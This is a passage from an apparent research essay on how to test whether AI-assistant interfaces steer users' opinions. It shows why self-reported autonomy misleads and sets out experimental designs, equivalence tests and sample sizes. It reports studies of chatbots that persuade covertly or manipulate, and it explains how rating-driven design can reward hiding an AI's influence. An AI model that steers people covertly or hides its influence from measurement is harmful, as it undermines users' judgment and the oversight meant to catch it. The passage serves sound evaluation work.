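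A third group of 33 people lost confidence and then regained it. They claimed less authorship and control than the steady group, but the researchers found no significant difference in how much chatbot text the two groups had used. The group may have been too small to reveal a difference, or people who had doubted themselves may have been more modest about their part in the essay. Park and colleagues compared groups rather than checking each person's claims against that person's logs, so an individual's claims could still have been very inaccurate.

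The count of shared sequences is also limited, because it measures the proportion of the chatbot's text that ended up in the essay, not the proportion of the essay that came from the chatbot. Someone who requested three different drafts and submitted one unchanged could get a fairly low score, because most of the chatbot's text went unused.

Even a perfect record of who wrote each word wouldn't measure influence on judgment. Someone can paste in a paragraph that defends a view they have held for years, or write every sentence themselves after a chatbot has changed their mind. In the 2023 social media experiment, people wrote most of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the assistant still shifted the group's opinions.

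### Two designs and a misleading score

The problem would remain even with larger studies and better-worded questions. Suppose that an interface changes the judgments of a share m of its users. If a share s of those people report having been influenced (the noticing rate) and a share f of everyone else do too (the false-report rate), the share of all users who report influence is

r = m·s + (1 − m)·f.

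A researcher who has only a questionnaire knows r and wants to know m. We can compare two hypothetical designs, assuming for simplicity that nobody reports an influence that didn't happen (f = 0).

| Invented example | Share moved (m) | Noticing rate (s) | Share reporting influence (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Design B | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Anyone who chose between the two designs by counting reports of influence would pick A, even though it changes four times as many people's judgments as B. Accounting for false reports doesn't necessarily correct this mistake. If 5% of the people whose judgments didn't change report influence under each design, the totals become 11% for A and 14.5% for B, so A still looks better.

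Perceived-autonomy scales are even less closely related to m than direct questions about influence are. Someone can notice an influence, welcome it and still report full control. P2, for example, saw that the essay was no longer neutral and was fine with it. If we count a low autonomy score as a report of influence, the noticing rate is probably lower than for a direct question. The false-report rate may be higher, since slow or confusing software can make people feel out of control without changing their minds.

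Questionnaires don't always mislead. The formula can also be written as

r = f + m·(s − f).

If two designs have the same noticing rate and the same false-report rate, and people who were moved are more likely to report influence than people who weren't, the design that moves more people will also get more reports. This may be roughly what happened in the stock experiment, where both versions of the chatbot argued openly for a ranking and the version that changed more rankings also got higher ratings for influence.

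If people are equally likely to report influence whether or not a design influenced them, the number of reports doesn't depend on how many people it influenced. The career-plan experiment in Bangladesh roughly fits this pattern, since students gave a biased assistant and a neutral one similar ratings for influence. If one design's influence is more visible than another's, the design that influences more people can get either more or fewer reports. A chatbot that argues and a phrase that appears at the cursor probably differ in this way.

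Rearranging the formula shows what a researcher would need in order to work out the share of people moved:

m = (r − f) / (s − f).

Unless we know how often influenced users report influence (s) and how often uninfluenced users report it (f), the share of users the interface influenced (m) could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 8% of users report influence, the interface may have influenced nobody, with 8% reporting it by mistake, or everybody, with only 8% noticing.

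The questionnaire can't supply s and f, because calculating them requires knowing how many people the interface moved. Suppose that researchers randomly assign people to a neutral assistant that changes nobody's mind or to a slanted one. With the neutral assistant, 6% report influence, so f is 6%. With the slanted one, 15% report it, and comparing the two groups' opinions shows that it moved 30%. The noticing rate is then

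s = (0.15 − 0.70 × 0.06) / 0.30 = 0.36, or 36%.

The calculation uses the 30% figure, which the questionnaire was supposed to reveal. It also assumes that nobody moved away from the assistant's position and that unmoved people make false reports equally often with both assistants. Researchers who run this experiment learn something useful about how well people notice influence, but they no longer need the questionnaire to find out how much influence this assistant had.

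### How good scores can reward concealment

A company that wants fewer users to report influence can reduce the influence or make it harder to notice. The next table again assumes no false reports.

| Invented version of one product | Share moved | Noticing rate | Share reporting influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Half the influence | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Same influence, half as noticeable | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
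| More influence, much less noticeable | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Less influence, with clear labels | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The second and third versions get the same score, although one influences twice as many people as the other. The fourth gets the best score but changes people's judgments the most. The fifth influences fewer people than the original but gets the worst score, because its labels help people recognise the influence.

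A company that tries many small changes and keeps whichever version gets the best ratings will keep changes that make influence less noticeable along with any that reduce it, even if nobody there intends this. For example, it might replace a chatbot that states an opinion with one that offers three suggestions, all leaning the same way. Users would have more choices and could accurately report that they had made them. If Bhat and colleagues are right that people persuade themselves more readily when they feel free to choose, the change could increase the chatbot's influence.

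The incentive could matter more as developers look for ways to include users' autonomy in their targets. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose AI agents that support a person's health, learning and relationships over long periods. They want to judge these agents partly by "agency-preservation metrics", so that an agent doesn't count as successful merely because people depend on it. The aim is sensible, but if the metric were a questionnaire about how independent people felt, an agent could score well by making people comfortable with their dependence.

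### Asking people how they changed

Other fields have also tested self-reports against randomised experiments. In their work on political information, Graham and Coppock attribute some of the errors to what they call response substitution. People asked how their attitude has changed often report their current attitude instead, as Democrats apparently did when asked about the accused Republican legislator.

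A later *Errata* note corrects four mistakes in the article but leaves its conclusion unchanged. Direct questions about change indicate the wrong direction of an effect far more often than counterfactual questions do. A designer who relied on direct questions could therefore misjudge both how much an interface had influenced people and in which direction.

The wording can also change the size of the apparent effect. After a new COVID variant emerged, SurveyMonkey asked some people whether they had become more concerned, and 39% said yes. Among people who got a counterfactual version of the question, only 17% gave answers that implied greater concern. SurveyMonkey concludes that the counterfactual version is more accurate, which fits Graham and Coppock's results. But the comparison doesn't show how much the variant changed people's concern, so the smaller number isn't necessarily the right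 one.

Something like response substitution might affect ratings of autonomy too. Judging how much control one had over an essay is harder than saying whether one is happy with it, so people may answer the easier question. The low control ratings for the PDF would fit this explanation, since people also found it the most tiring way to read. Testing it would take experiments like those Graham and Coppock ran on political attitudes, but with autonomy scales.

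### Could researchers calibrate the scale?

Researchers could run experiments once to measure both autonomy scores and influence for a range of interfaces. They could then work out how the two are related and use the scores alone to judge new designs.

People who design health and political campaigns have relied on a similar shortcut, asking a sample of people how persuasive draft messages seem and using the ones with the best ratings. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. It concludes that such ratings are valuable for developing campaigns. However, the 0.41 is an estimate that assumes both measures are perfectly reliable, so the correlation between actual ratings and attitudes would be lower.

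The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objects that this is the wrong kind of evidence. In *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019), O'Keefe argues that correlations between individuals' ratings and the effects on them cannot show that the better-rated message is the more effective one. A small invented example shows why. Three people see one message and three see another:

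| Invented example | Ratings of persuasiveness | Points moved toward the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 2, 4 and 6 (average 4) | 3, 5 and 7 (average 5) |
| Message 2 | 3, 5 and 7 (average 5) | 2, 4 and 6 (average 4) |

Across all six people, ratings correlate strongly with movement (0.83): people who found their message more persuasive tended to move further. But message 1 has the larger effect despite its lower ratings, so a campaign that went by the ratings would choose message 2, the weaker message.

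The same can happen with interfaces. Within each design, the AI may most influence the people who feel least in control, while the design with the higher average autonomy score influences more people overall. To support a calibrated scale, researchers would need to compare average scores across many designs, not just individual scores across many users.

Even then, the scale might not help much. Suppose that designs' scores and their actual influence both followed bell curves, with a correlation as strong as 0.41. Of two designs picked at random, the one with the better score would be the less influential one about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

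A calibration would also have to hold for designs that nobody had tested. People's reports reflected a chatbot's influence fairly well when they ranked shares, but poorly when they watched moving dots, so figures from one kind of interface may not apply to another. If companies began to compete on the score, they would have a reason to look for designs that scored well without influencing people any less, and the calibration would no longer hold. Calibration is more promising for small changes to a single product, as long as the changes don't affect how visible the AI's influence is and researchers repeat the experiment from time to time.

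### When a helpful design is harder to use

People may also rate a design lower because it makes them think. In an experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces that interrupt people before they accept an AI's advice, for example by having them make their own decision first. The interruptions reduced overreliance, which is following an AI's advice when it is wrong. But people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so choosing a design by its ratings would have ruled out the most effective ones.

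Those ratings were about people's experience of using the designs, and a harder design doesn't always make people feel less in control. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students revised essays with two kinds of AI feedback, one given in an ordinary chat window and the other as short comments attached to particular words or sentences.

Students rated the mental demand of the comments at 81 out of 100, compared with 52 for the chat. Yet they felt more in control with the comments (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5) and were much more likely to consider themselves the main contributor to the revision. One student described pasting in the chatbot's whole revised essay, but said of the comments, "I had to actually think about changes".

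The logs support these reports. When students corrected grammar and style, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments. The chat also led them to change more of the document (22.5%) than the comments did (6.8%). When they worked on the structure of the argument, they still pasted longer passages from the chat, but the share of the document they changed did not differ significantly between the two.

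Lou and colleagues suggest that attaching comments to the text can reduce overreliance. Their evidence makes this plausible, but they didn't test whether students rejected bad advice more often. A student could type in every change suggested in a task's 14 or so comments without pasting a word or questioning any of the advice.

Effort alone doesn't protect people either. When the animated dog's alerts about manipulation required a written response, they didn't reliably reduce the share of manipulative recommendations people followed. Designers therefore can't assume that an interface works because people find it demanding or because they like it.

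### What the ratings are good for

Feeling in control matters in itself. People may dislike a tool that constantly overrides them even if it never changes their opinions. Qin and colleagues found that a feature intended to give writers more control made them feel they had less, and a developer would want to know this regardless of how the feature affected the essays' arguments.

A task can also make people feel less in control, even without an AI's influence. Before designing their tool, Chen and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had been involved in legal proceedings, and 29 said that difficulty understanding their judgments had made them feel anxious, helpless or dissatisfied. An interface that relieves these feelings is useful, and a questionnaire is a good way to find out whether it does. The designers can say that readers felt more in control without claiming that the interface left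 the readers' conclusions unchanged.

Philosophers who hold the endorsement view of autonomy might also give the ratings more weight, since they could accept that P2 was autonomous. But whether the assistant steered P2 is a separate question about cause and effect.

Low scores can also reveal coercion. People probably almost always notice when software refuses to let them continue, nags them until they agree or replaces their words without permission, so if hardly anyone complains, there probably isn't much of this pressure. A high score is therefore some reassurance about open pressure, but little reassurance that an assistant isn't quietly leaving out one side of an argument, because people are much less likely to notice that.

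A low perceived-autonomy score can have several causes. In Rismani and colleagues' study, one person felt less in control under the time limit, and another did after they "just kept asking for suggestions". Neither problem means the assistant was pushing them toward anything. If scores fall after a company adds a warning about bias, people may find the warning irritating, or they may have begun to notice an influence that was already there.

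## How to test whether an interface leaves users' judgment alone

To test whether an interface protects people's judgment, researchers have to measure what people conclude, not just how independent they felt. Suppose a company builds an assistant that helps people think through whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. Its designers add a side panel showing the strongest objection to whatever the assistant has just said. They believe the panel stops the assistant from steering anyone, and an experiment could test this.

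### Setting up the experiment

People rate their support for the policy in a private online survey two or three weeks before the session, as in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment. They also give their views on 20 other subjects in the same survey. Asking just before the session could commit people to their answers and would make the study's purpose easy to guess.

The researchers then randomly assign people to five groups:

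| Group | Assistant | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favours the policy | Ordinary |
| 2 | Opposes the policy | Ordinary |
| 3 | Favours the policy | With the panel |
| 4 | Opposes the policy | With the panel |
| 5 | None | Background facts and a blank page |

Everyone spends ten minutes on the question, including the people without an AI, because thinking about an issue can change someone's mind by itself.

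The side the assistant argues must not depend on what a person already thinks. In Orchinik and Rand's warning experiments, the chatbot argued against most people's starting position, so some of the movement toward its side may have been the usual drift of extreme ratings toward the middle. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the before-and-after changes are "not clean causal estimates" of persuasion, although the comparison between people with and without a warning is sound.

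The DISARM experiment has the same limitation. Smith and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot about claims they had rated low, and the chatbot always tried to raise those ratings. Belief in the claims rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the labels and by 3.3 points with them. The labels caused the 12-point difference, but we can't tell how much of the 15.3-point rise the chatbot caused.

Researchers also have to decide how strongly the assistant should push its position. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations about feminism, the model was told to hold a position if it was tenable, but it was not told to persuade. A company could accidentally release an assistant with a mild slant like this. An assistant told to persuade would be a harder test for the panel.

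A week after the session, everyone fills in another survey on mixed subjects, which includes the question about facial recognition. The researchers ask about the assistant only after this survey. Asking earlier would reveal what the study was for, and someone who had just denied being influenced might choose an opinion that fitted the denial.

### The gap between opposed assistants

Steering is the average view of the people whose assistant favoured the policy, minus the average view of the people whose assistant opposed it. The researchers picked the assistant's side at random and kept everything else the same, so a gap larger than chance would explain is due to the side the assistant took.

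The amount of opinion change doesn't measure this. Imagine two interfaces, each tested on 100 people with a favourable assistant and 100 with a critical one, where half of each group supported the policy beforehand:

| Invented example | Interface X | Interface Y |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sides with the favourable assistant | 20 toward the policy, 20 away | 10 toward the policy |
| Changed sides with the critical assistant | 20 toward the policy, 20 away | 10 away from the policy |
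| Final support in the two groups | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
| Steering gap | 0 points | 20 points |

Four times as many people changed sides with X as with Y, but only Y steered its users. X may have helped people think or confused them, but their conclusions didn't depend on which assistant they got.

Experiments often report how many people changed their views. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that opposed it, but so did 31% of those who talked with a balanced chatbot. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six language models, most of them about policy proposals. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Neither the 31% nor the 44% shows whether people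 moved in a common direction.

The steering gap also doesn't measure bias that both assistants share. If the underlying model is biased against surveillance and this affects what both assistants write, both groups will end up less favourable to facial recognition, but the gap won't reveal it. Comparing them with the group without an AI will, because average support across the two assisted groups will be lower.

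The test needs groups with the ordinary interface because a small gap with the panel might only mean that the assistants were unconvincing. The company needs to show both that the panel reduces the gap and that the remaining gap is too small to matter. For example, the 3.3-point rise that remained with DISARM's labels has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.2 points.

### Why "no significant effect" is not enough

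Suppose the company tests the panel on 50 people per group and finds a steering gap of d = 0.10, which is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.49. That range includes the gap of about 0.41 that the two assistants produced in people's opinions in the 2023 social media experiment, so the company's result can't show that the panel protects anyone.

Researchers often mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and this mistake was in almost all of them.

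An equivalence test can show that a gap is smaller than some limit, though no experiment can prove that it is exactly zero. The researchers first decide on the smallest gap that would matter, say d = 0.15 in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap of 0.15 or more toward the assistant's side and the other to rule out a gap that large in the opposite direction. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the gap lies between the limits. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between −0.15 and 0.15.

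A real effect can be small enough to pass this test. Velez and colleagues' secretly persuasive chatbot moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0 to 0.069, which is just distinguishable from zero by a one-sided test. Two chatbots that each moved people this far in opposite directions would create a gap of about 0.07, or 0.14 at the top of the interval, which is still inside the limit. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend an extension, three-sided testing, which also lets researchers conclude that an effect is larger than the limit, so a design can clearly fail.

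Researchers need to justify their choice of limit. If the public is evenly split on facial recognition, a gap of 0.15 is about six percentage points of support, which could decide a close vote. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis can use the smallest effect their resources allow them to study. With 100 people per group, that limit would be about 0.41. This advice is reasonable for exploratory psychology but bad for a safety claim, because the smallest studies would be the easiest to pass. An interface that allowed as much steering as the 2023 assistants did could have an effect right at that limit.

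### How many people the test needs

Lakens gives this approximate formula for the number of people in each group when the true gap is zero:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the limit. The value of z₁ is 1.645, which corresponds to a one-sided 5% test. The value of z₂ is 1.282, which gives the study an 80% chance of passing both tests. For a limit of 0.15,

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.15² ≈ 760.

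The company therefore needs about 760 people in each of the two groups that use the panel, or about 3,800 in total if all five groups are the same size. That sample would also give it an 80% chance of detecting that the panel reduces the gap by 0.20. A limit of 0.10 would require 1,713 people per group. If the panel lets a little steering through, so that the true gap is 0.05, the company would need about 1,240 people per group to show that the gap is below 0.15.

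Interface studies are usually much smaller. The last column shows the narrowest limit that each group size could support with the same 80% chance:

| Study | People per group | Narrowest limit (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues' essay experiment | 23 | 0.86 |
| *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* | About 28 | 0.79 |
| Minimum that Smith and colleagues calculated for DISARM | 130 | 0.36 |
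| The example above | 760 | 0.15 |

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes two studies of flattering AI with 200 and 198 people, so even a comparison of two equal groups could rule out only differences of about 0.41 or more. These studies had other aims, and many were large enough for them. Smith and colleagues, for example, wanted to detect a difference of 0.35 and recruited far more people than that required. But a study large enough to detect a large effect can be far too small to rule out a modest one.

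Adjusting for people's answers to the earlier survey reduces the number of participants the test needs. If their first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number falls by about half, to roughly 390 per group. Velez and colleagues' margin of error was less than half what a simple comparison of groups that size would give, presumably because they knew so much about participants' earlier views.

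### Sorting people by what they report

Once the results are in, the company may be tempted to analyze separately the users who said the assistant hadn't influenced them. If those users' views are the same whichever assistant they had, the company could claim that users who feel independent really are.

This comparison undoes the random assignment, because people make the report after the assistant has affected them. Krügel and colleagues took the same risk when they dropped people who failed checks given after the advice. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals relied on data sorted or adjusted in ways that risk this error.

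In the next example, each assistant changes 20 people's minds out of 100:

| Invented example | Favourable assistant | Critical assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would support the policy without an AI | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 points |
| Support it afterwards | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 points |
| Support among people who deny influence, if everyone reports accurately | 50 of 80 | 30 of 80 | 25 points |
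| Support among people who deny influence, if 40 of the 70 who agree with the assistant credit it | 30 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 0 points |

In the third row, everyone who denied being influenced was right, but there is still a gap of 25 points between the groups. This is because the comparison leaves out the people who changed their minds and said so, who were opponents of the policy in one group and supporters in the other. In the last row there is no gap, although some of the people who denied being influenced may well have changed their minds because of the assistant.

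Other data collected during or after the session can cause the same problem. Smith and colleagues found that people who more often replied to the manipulative chatbot without pushing back moved further toward its objective (a correlation of 0.28). They rightly don't conclude that pushing back protects people, since someone who is starting to agree has less reason to argue. People who quit can also distort the results. If people who dislike contradiction leave because the panel annoys them, those who remain are no longer comparable with the ordinary group.

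Researchers can safely compare the average reports of whole groups, or split people by something measured before the session, such as their earlier opinion.

### Repeated trials with the same person

Researchers can learn more about individuals by giving each person many short trials. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people judge 24 claims before and after reading an AI response. Half of the claims were opinions, and for these the AI agreed with the person's first answer half the time. Drift toward the middle therefore counted as movement toward the AI in some trials and away from it in others, so it should roughly cancel out. On average, people moved 10.9 points out of 100 toward the AI's side.

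Participants also rated the AI's influence after every claim, and these ratings were partly accurate. Hesitantly worded responses moved people least, and people rated them the least influential. After adjusting for other factors, however, people moved about 25 points further when they thought the AI disagreed with them than when they thought it agreed, but reported about 4 points less influence. They had more room to move when it disagreed, which explains some of the extra movement but not why they reported less influence.

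Twelve claims are still too few to measure how easily a particular person is steered. If the shift in someone's opinion typically varies by 25 points from claim to claim, their average over 12 claims has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is larger than the usual effect. A hundred claims would reduce the margin to about 5 points. Even then, the average would describe the person's general tendency, not what they would have thought about one claim if they had received the opposite response.

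Asking about influence after every claim may also show people what the study is about. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the screen still showed people's first rating when they gave the second, which could have encouraged them to stay close to it.

Designers can also compare interfaces by having each person use all of them. In one experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 769 writers each used an unmodified assistant and two versions designed to make writers seem less politically extreme, in random order. If our company did this, people who had used the panel might keep looking for objections after it was gone, which would make the ordinary interface appear safer than it is.

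### The 2026 self-reflection experiment

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a chatbot meant to help people think about a policy without telling them what to think. Its instructions were to ask about their reasons, assumptions and understanding of the other side, and not to argue for or against the policy. Each of the 1,173 participants considered one of three American policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some people to work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

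People spent seven minutes talking with the chatbot, working alone on written answers to similar questions, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy in groups of three, and a language model scored their messages for quality. Discussions scored higher after the chatbot than after the video (d = 0.31).

| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
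| Average movement before the discussion, in either direction (7-point scale) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement by the end, in either direction | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The chatbot prompted more people to reconsider, but people in the other two conditions caught up during the discussion. By the end, people had moved against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement by about a third of a point each on average, and had hardly moved on broadcasting. The direction didn't differ across the three conditions.

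Li and colleagues argue that the chatbot doesn't systematically steer people, because the total amount of change was the same in every condition. But equal amounts of change can't establish this, as with interfaces X and Y. The finding about direction is better evidence, since it makes a strong push toward one side of these policies unlikely. The small amount of movement does too, because even if every change during the reflection had gone the same way, the average would have shifted by only 0.42 points.

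A weaker push is still possible. Li and colleagues report no equivalence test, and they compared directions only after the group discussion, which could have diluted the chatbot's effect. With about 390 people per condition, a simple comparison of the existing ratings from just before the discussion could support a limit of about 0.21, and adjusting for earlier views could narrow it.

The experiment also didn't include versions of the chatbot with opposing slants, so it can't show whether this style of conversation would protect people from a slanted model. When one participant who supported the Medicaid requirement remarked that health leads to wealth, the chatbot asked how needing to be healthy to work fitted with the idea that people should contribute in return for help. That question was fair, but questions can imply arguments, and a slanted model could ask such questions of only one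 side. Li and colleagues warn that even a carefully designed neutral AI could steer people unintentionally.

### What behavioural evidence leaves open

Even a well-designed experiment measures only what people say or do in a study, where some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Hiding the question among others makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A choice that involves money can also help. For example, Orchinik and Rand's first experiment included a decision about which of two housing organisations should receive $100.

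A week is also a short time for influence to build up. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income every week and found no clear sign that the effect of the secret persuasion was growing, but their study lasted only eight weeks. After five weeks, only a third of the people given the persuasive chatbot had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone, which raised the share to 60%. The chatbot's average effect on everyone given it was 0.034 standard deviations. If it had no effect on people who never came across the subject, its average effect on those who did was about 0.057. An interface could therefore pass an equivalence test in ordinary use because the subject rarely came up. Laboratory experiments are better for measuring the effect when it does come up.

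A steering gap doesn't prove manipulation, either. If both assistants make true and relevant points, a reasonable person will tend to move toward the side they heard more about. But their conclusion still depends on a random choice by the researchers, and the panel was supposed to prevent that by supplying the other side.

A shift that both assistants cause compared with no AI is harder to judge, because people may simply have learned something. Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing such shifts with deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups. Across 65 proposals, average opinions tended to move in similar ways after conversations with AI and after the polls. People who had talked with the AI about travel showed no such pattern. This is some reassurance about the direction of the influence,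 though Hewitt and colleagues recognise that people could reach the same conclusions for worse reasons. Unlike the AI conversations, the polls also brought people's views closer together.

Finally, an interface could eliminate steering by making people ignore the AI. To check for this, the company could add factual questions on which the assistant is randomly right or wrong. A good panel would make people less likely to follow the wrong answers without making them much less likely to follow the right ones. Smith and colleagues had no honest chatbot for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether DISARM's labels would also have made people less likely to follow good advice.

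### What to ask users

The company should still ask people about their experience, because the opinion survey can't show whether the panel is confusing, tiring or insulting. One of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed, P6, was angry that the assistant gave examples before the essay had an overview. A developer could fix that without knowing whether the assistant had changed anyone's opinion.

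Questions about influence are also useful if they come after the final opinion question and meet the criteria for a good test of awareness. Because the experiment measures steering separately, the researchers can compare users' answers across the opposed groups to see whether the panel makes the assistant's slant easier to notice. With further assumptions, they can also estimate the rate at which users notice it.

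Researchers should end by telling participants which side the assistant was set up to favour, then asking whether they object to how they reached their view and whether they want to change it. On Christman's account of autonomy, it matters a good deal whether they object, and only they can say. But participants who say they would have reached the same view if the assistant had not favoured a side are still guessing.
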